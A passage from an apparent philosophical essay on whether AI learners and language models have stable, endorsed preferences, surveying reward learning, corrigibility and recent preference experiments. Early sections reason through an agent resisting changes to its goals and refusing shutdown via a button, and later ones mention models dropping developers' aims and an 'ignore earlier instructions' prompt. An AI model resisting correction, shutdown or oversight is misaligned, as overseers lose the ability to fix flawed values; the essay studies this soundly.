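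Armstrong and colleagues would prevent this by making the right goal depend only on facts that the learner cannot affect. If its instructions are to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the learner has an incentive to write the note itself. Instructions that refer to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the learner on remove that incentive. But a learner can almost certainly steer any learning process that people can modify while it is running. To prevent steering, designers must get a great deal right beforehand, and many of them wanted a system that learns its goals because they doubted they could do that.

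### Protecting present values

Armstrong's agent at least treats its goals as something it could be wrong about, whereas the first pond learner does not. Suppose the pond learner can plan ahead, and it predicts that an engineer is about to give it the second learner's reward function. If it prevents this, it will fill the pond on each of its next hundred runs, which it scores as 100 if we ignore the discount. If it doesn't, it will drain the pond a hundred times. Its new reward function would score that as 100 too, but it has to decide using its current one, which scores it as −100. So it has a strong reason to stop the engineer.

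As Hudson observes, the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since a goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. It applies equally if the goal is a mistake. Greater intelligence would not help, because it would only make the learner better at predicting what the engineer would do.

The argument assumes an agent that can predict changes to its goals and cares what happens after them. The simple learner with states A and B does not plan this way, and if B's reward changed, its estimates would change to match. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that such arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas AI systems trained on human writing take in many values that are often inconsistent. That makes these systems less likely to defend one goal single-mindedly, but an agent with five goals would still have reason to resist a change that threatened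 most of them.

People guard some desires against change more than others. Few of us mind that our taste in music may be different in twenty years, but Frankfurt's wholehearted lover cannot bring herself to do anything that might weaken her love. This may be because a loving mother wants her child to be well in twenty years, whereas someone who enjoys a song usually just wants to hear it now.

Hudson has devised a way to alter nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept corrections. In the main example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it may receive a request to shut down, and a button off its path disables such requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 6 if it obeys, while pressing the button first is worth 9. The agent will refuse unless its designers forbid refusal, in which case it will press the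 button.

Hudson instead scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, if it obeys. Going straight and obeying scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and pressing the button scores 9.1 at most. The agent receives its score as soon as it chooses and aims only at that score, so it has no reason to protect its goal from later changes. Hudson calls goals that allow such changes corrigible. However, the agent would accept a bad correction as readily as a good one, so the quality of its goals depends on the people who send the corrections.

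### What would a second-order desire be?

The first pond learner prefers to keep its reward function. This sounds like a second-order desire, but it follows from what the learner already wants and so can never oppose those wants. No learner of this kind could be in the unwilling addict's position. A designer could add a reward for having one reward function rather than another, and the learner might then be in conflict. But this would be just another reward, and Watson's question would still apply, which is why a second-order desire should have any special authority.

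As of January 2025, according to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), nobody had investigated whether AI systems are capable of the self-reflection that Frankfurt's second-order desires require, or what exactly that would mean. The nearest idea came from Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), who wrote in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that an agent with a long task must sometimes ask whether what it is doing is still worth doing. One test, which they call counterfactual priority change, is whether the agent would have set different priorities if it had known what it knows now. Ruth applies this test when, after three weekends repairing a hatch, she realises she would have bought a new one if she had known how long the repair would take.

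The test is useful for hatches, but Ruth may go on to ask whether she would have wanted a boat at all. Similarly, an AI system might apply the test to the aims its developers gave it, and drop them. Lucassen and colleagues consider this a greater risk if the system's preferences are unstable. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. An earlier forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, calls alignment "unreflective" when it is not meant to survive the system's own reflection on its values.

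A system that reviews its aims can reject one it has been pursuing, so it is more like Frankfurt's persons than the pond learner is. But Watson's account fits it better, because it judges which aims deserve priority rather than which desire it wants to act on. It has to use some of its preferences to judge the others. The first pond learner could review its aims every minute and never find a reason to drain the pond, because it has no other preference that could count against filling it.

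*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes parts of this more precise by formally defining reflective endorsement. Under its definition, a person endorses a course of events if she is not dissatisfied with it when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with. The definition applies to the users of AI systems, not the systems themselves. It also has the problem Carlsmith noticed, since successful brainwashing would satisfy it.

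Others have let language models edit the instructions they run on. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found that values such as honesty and curiosity kept appearing in what six models wrote for themselves, although the study measured their words and not their behaviour. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over safe ones. The agents' performance differed less when they could revise these statements. Perhaps the revisions brought back tendencies that the underlying model already had. An agent may also rewrite an instruction just because it expects the new wording to produce better code. That preference is instrumental and, like the pond learner's, is not a second-order desire.

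### When a network can no longer learn

A learner's preferences may also stop changing because it has lost the ability to change them. Many neural networks contain units that multiply an input by a weight and output the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the output. Suppose one such unit estimates the value of state B. Its input is always 1 and its weight is 0.2, so its estimate is 0.2. Then B, which normally gives a reward of 1, gives −1 on a single unusual visit. The prediction error is −1.2, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the weight falls to −0.4.

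The unit now outputs 0 and would still do so if the weight were slightly higher or lower, so training no longer changes the weight. When B's reward returns to 1, the prediction error is 1 on every visit, but the estimate stays at 0. Priya learned nothing more about the choir because she stopped going, but this unit would learn nothing even with new evidence every week.

A large network can lose a few units in this way without much harm. If it loses many, it may learn new things much more slowly than a freshly made network. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and dead units are only one of its causes.

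A network in this condition can look like one whose preferences have settled, because neither changes with further experience. A prediction error that never shrinks in a world that does not vary is a sign that something is wrong. If there is no error, an engineer can change the reward from B and see whether the network's estimate follows. Brandt's test for rational desires does not distinguish a settled preference from an inability to learn, since a desire can pass it only because the person can no longer unlearn it.

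## Are the preferences of language models stable, and does reflection change them?

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast collection of human writing to continue text, then trained further to answer as an assistant. It usually stops learning after release because conversations normally don't change its weights, not because it has dead units. Researchers therefore can't watch a released model's preferences settle over the years as Ruth's did. But they can ask it many questions and check whether its answers are consistent, have it reflect before it answers, or train similar models in different ways and compare them.

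### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Much of this work builds on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They asked a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as one in which it receives a pet parrot and one in which AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The model had to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the choice, and then fitted a utility to every outcome.

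The utility of an outcome is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 0.5, a kayak 0 and a book token −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1. The model should choose the parrot over the kayak 69 per cent of the time, the kayak over the token 69 per cent of the time, and the parrot over the token 84 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumed these variances could work out the means from the first two pairs alone and then check the prediction for the third. Researchers test a fitted scale in this way, on choices they held out when fitting it.

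Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models among 500 outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

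Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved, whether of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species. The fitted scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the least accurate of the 28 scales reached 0.889.

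Both results concern coherence and don't support claims about endorsement or accuracy. A program that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would produce no cycles, and a scale fitted to some of its choices would perfectly predict the rest. The students whose bids depended on their social security numbers were coherent in much the same way.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

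Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told it that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its own ranking. A panel of three language models judged the entries without being told what was at stake.

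Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. They were also no better than entries written for no outcome at all.

The models could have been doing their best already, or the judges might have been unable to recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities by adding a plea to try hard, and the resulting entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also took some account of the sponsor, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may be unrelated to the rankings.

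Quinn's man tries to turn on radios without seeing anything good in it. These models are almost the opposite, since they rank outcomes consistently but do not try harder for the ones they rank highly. People might not always try harder for outcomes they prefer, either. A translator who would rather a sponsor funded a hospital than a golf course might not translate any better for the hospital, especially if she doubted that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So the rankings may affect what a model chooses or recommends without affecting how hard it tries.

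### Doing the chosen task

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to do the tasks they chose, because a choice between imaginary outcomes commits a model to nothing. In one experiment, models chose between sorting a short list and sorting one twice as long, or between writing a certain number of crossword clues and writing twice as many. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative task with the same length of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

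In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, with many of the questions taken from the website Quora. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This trait lowered a question's rating by 310 points on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 310 points below an opponent loses about six games in seven. The models strongly favoured what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which the researchers had derived from what models wrote when they could write about anything. This preference may be unsurprising, because whatever makes a model likely to write about a topic unprompted may also make it likely to pick a question on that topic.

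Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, so the link between coherence and capability does not depend on imaginary outcomes. But several models strongly tended to pick options based on their position, which Wang and colleagues had to correct for statistically. They also cite Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

Economists make people live with their choices to give them a reason to choose what they really want. The same requirement may not give a model such a reason, because it is unclear whether sorting 160 words is any burden to it. The requirement does bring the experiment closer to a test of accuracy, since a task could turn out better or worse than expected. However, Wang and colleagues measured which tasks the models chose, not whether doing a task changed what they chose next, so their evidence is also about coherence.

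### One ordering or several?

A model might also be inconsistent because it switches between several consistent orderings. Suppose it answers a third of the time from each of these:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | coffee | juice |
| 2 | coffee | juice | tea |
| 3 | juice | tea | coffee |

Tea ranks above coffee in orderings 1 and 3, coffee above juice in 1 and 2, and juice above tea in 2 and 3. The model will therefore choose tea over coffee two-thirds of the time, and it will choose coffee over juice and juice over tea just as often, although no single ordering contains a cycle.

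In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this pattern in seven models with publicly available weights. The models repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of 50 cities and the half-lives of 50 isotopes. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

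If a model has one preference ordering and the same kind of random noise affects every item, then when it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than such noise could explain. They also apply this criticism to the method of Mazeika and colleagues, but not quite fairly, because that method lets the variance differ between outcomes and so can allow some violations. It still cannot produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean must be preferred more than half the time.

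A statistical model with several orderings often predicted held-out choices better than one with a single ordering, though one ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task. The number needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one ordering for the runaway car but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five for the car.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may contain a "parliament of thoughts", but the factual tasks are a reason for caution. Explaining how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of cities also took nearly five orderings, although only one is correct, presumably because the model has several unreliable ways of guessing. Several orderings for the car might likewise reflect confusion rather than several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that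 models choose as if from several orderings. Their result is evidence that a model's choices are not coherent taken together, though each may still come from a coherent ordering.

### Changing the terms of the choice

Suppose a model would rather a town get a clinic that opens two days a week than a library. It should also prefer a clinic that opens five days a week to the library. If it chooses the library over the five-day clinic, its preferences form a cycle, unless it thinks the longer hours make the clinic worse. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) based a test on this idea. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. Models compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model passed on a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

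| Size of GPT-5.4 | Passed when answering at once | Passed when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The result also depends on what counts as a better version. Other language models wrote the versions and checked their order, though people also reviewed them. Neither point explains why the middle-sized model did better than the largest, even though Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence increases with size.

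The two results are compatible if a scale can predict choices from a fixed list without capturing what makes the items better or worse. Ruth's friend could learn from fifty of her choices that she ranks the marina above the garden centre, without knowing whether she would like the marina more if it had a café. Ajayi and colleagues test a more demanding kind of coherence, which matters to anyone who relies on a model in situations its developers did not foresee. Their results also give some evidence that reflection helps, since every size of GPT-5.4 was more coherent when it reasoned first.

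### Does deliberation bring actions into line?

More coherent choices may still not match the values a model says it has. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* with requests for advice about everyday dilemmas. They asked a model which of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, it should encourage or discourage when advising the person. They then had it write the advice, either immediately or after four written steps of reasoning. Another language model judged which values the advice supported.

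Agreement between the stated values and the advice was modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3, the four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning first lowered the score by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini-3-Flash. Achievement or power often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but was then missing from its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train models to give socially acceptable answers. Rewriting the finished advice brought it closer to the stated values more reliably than correcting the reasoning did.

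This evidence is relevant to endorsement, insofar as models endorse the values they state, but not to accuracy, because no model learned how anyone fared after taking its advice. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made the advice worse. A woman might say that her friend should put security first, then think hard about the friend's dull job and advise her to leave it. She may have lost sight of her values, or she may have found that security matters less in this case than she thought. Asking the models to state their values again after reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities.

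### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also reflect on the instructions that guide it. Stroganov had six models do this in 54 runs, nine for each model. Each model began with no instructions, drafted some, tried the draft in test conversations, and then adopted it, revised it or declared that it had finished. In a third of the runs the model had no set goal, in a third it had to make itself happier, and in a third it had to improve itself.

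In every run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said they had finished revising, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs, and in another it was still revising after 101 rounds. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro described itself as a weaver, then rejected this because a tapestry is dead and called itself a gardener instead. It then rejected the gardener for having too much to manage, and within a few rounds it was calling itself a weaver again, having given a reason for each change.

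Stroganov also checked whether new instructions improved the answers. A model working under its old instructions compared an answer produced under those instructions with an answer to the same question produced under the new ones, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, although it had described its revisions as great advances. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred the old answer eight times and the new one three times. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new answer in seven of ten comparisons, but most of the improvement came from its first set of instructions.

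This is a better test of endorsement than asking a model whether it approves of what it has become, because the judgement comes from the version of the model that existed before the change. GPT-4o's results also support Stroganov's caution that stable stated values do not guarantee stable behaviour. If a model can rewrite its instructions a hundred times without noticeably changing its answers, the words "honest" and "curious" in those instructions may have little effect on its behaviour.

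The runs are weak evidence that reflection produced the values the models shared, because the first instructions the models adopted already contained them. When Stroganov asked models about their values without any revision, each gave answers closer to its own final instructions than to those of any other model. The values probably came from earlier training. A model's stopping early doesn't show that its values are stable, because two rounds hardly test them.

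### How training affects persistence

If a model's values come from its training, how firmly it holds them may also depend on that training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three fairly small models on survey questions that divide Americans, for example by party, and varied the share of answers from each side. The models first imitated example answers. In later stages, they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, from rewards for answers they produced themselves, or from both.

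The models' answers were usually more one-sided than their training data. For instance, if 70 per cent of the example answers were Democrats' answers, a model would give the Democrats' answer to more than 70 per cent of the questions covered in training. When models reasoned before answering, they stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make models switch sides. The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave the Republican answer after two stages of training that left them all leaning towards Democrats.

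| Leaning after first stage | Told to ignore earlier instructions and switch | Last stage of training partly undone |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

These versions currently gave much the same answers, but they differed in how easily they changed position. The version that began neutral was the easiest to sway with an instruction. The version that had reversed its position resisted the instruction, but reverted when the researchers weakened its latest training. The order of the two later methods mainly affected how one-sided the models became and had little effect on how easily they switched.

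These results measure whether preferences persist, not whether they are coherent, endorsed or accurate. They also don't show that a preference would survive new information, because an instruction to switch gives the model no information about taxes or guns. A model that never switches may just be unresponsive.

Preferences can even pass from one model to another without any evidence about the things preferred. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on a politically one-sided model's answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems, and the smaller models acquired its political leaning even though they had learned nothing about politics that could justify it.

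### Is endorsement evidence if training produced it?

Some developers want a model to agree with the values they give it. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* reported on 21 January 2026 that Anthropic had released a new "constitution" for its Claude models. *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith, who doubts that reflection has a single end point, wrote significant parts. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and Anthropic explains the rules it does set because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them".

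If Claude reached that kind of agreement by considering the reasons, it would be close to endorsement on reflection. But Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training data for future models, including conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Claude is therefore meant to assess the reasoning in a document that helps determine how it makes that assessment.

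Frankfurt would say that this origin does not stop the endorsement from being Claude's own. But whether the endorsement is evidence that the values are good depends on how likely Claude would have been to endorse bad ones. Suppose the reasoning in such a document has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and a model trained on it would agree 95 per cent of the time if the reasoning were sound and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. The model's agreement would raise that probability only to about 54 per cent, while an objection would lower it to 20 per cent. On these figures, developers would learn much more from an objection than from agreement.

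Nobody knows the real figures, but an experiment could estimate them. Developers could train some models on documents with good reasoning and otherwise similar models on documents with deliberately bad reasoning, then compare how often each group objected. If both groups agreed equally often, their agreement would be no evidence that the values were good. It might still be some evidence that the training had worked, but the findings of Stroganov and Rakshit and colleagues are a reason to check the models' behavior too.

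Anthropic's priorities do not depend on Claude's agreement. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The stated reason is that training is far from perfect and may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. A model with flawed values might sincerely endorse them, so its endorsement could not replace that oversight.

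### Are these dispositions desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems have desires. They focus mainly on language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do, and changed its plans to suit them.

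If a desire is a disposition to act, this agent wanted to hold a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would also say it wanted to, because they attribute desires to anything whose behavior makes sense in terms of desires. Without the goal of a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations.

The theory that ties desire to pleasure counts against this if the agent cannot feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. That is a fair objection, but the action-based theory may attribute desires too readily. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some versions of the action-based theory even a simple reinforcement learner has beliefs, and many of the theories they favour would imply that the learner has desires too. The program that fills the pond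 would then want the pond to be full. Anyone who denies that Quinn's man wants the radios on has a reason to doubt that the program wants this.

The case is weaker for a language model that only answers "A" or "B". Its choices may fit a scale, but a disposition to bring something about should involve more than picking it from a list, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did not work harder for what they ranked highly. Wang and colleagues' models did act on their choices, but Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model is attracted to anything.

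Railton's learning account requires more than either theory, since experience must be able to correct the desire. A released model whose weights no longer change can't keep such a correction between conversations, but the agent in Smallville could record one in its files. Suppose it expected a great deal from its party, held several that went badly, and planned fewer each time. That would resemble Ruth's loss of interest in sailing. The resemblance would be weaker if the agent had only noted that the residents prefer lunch, because that would teach it how to give a party without correcting its desire to give one.
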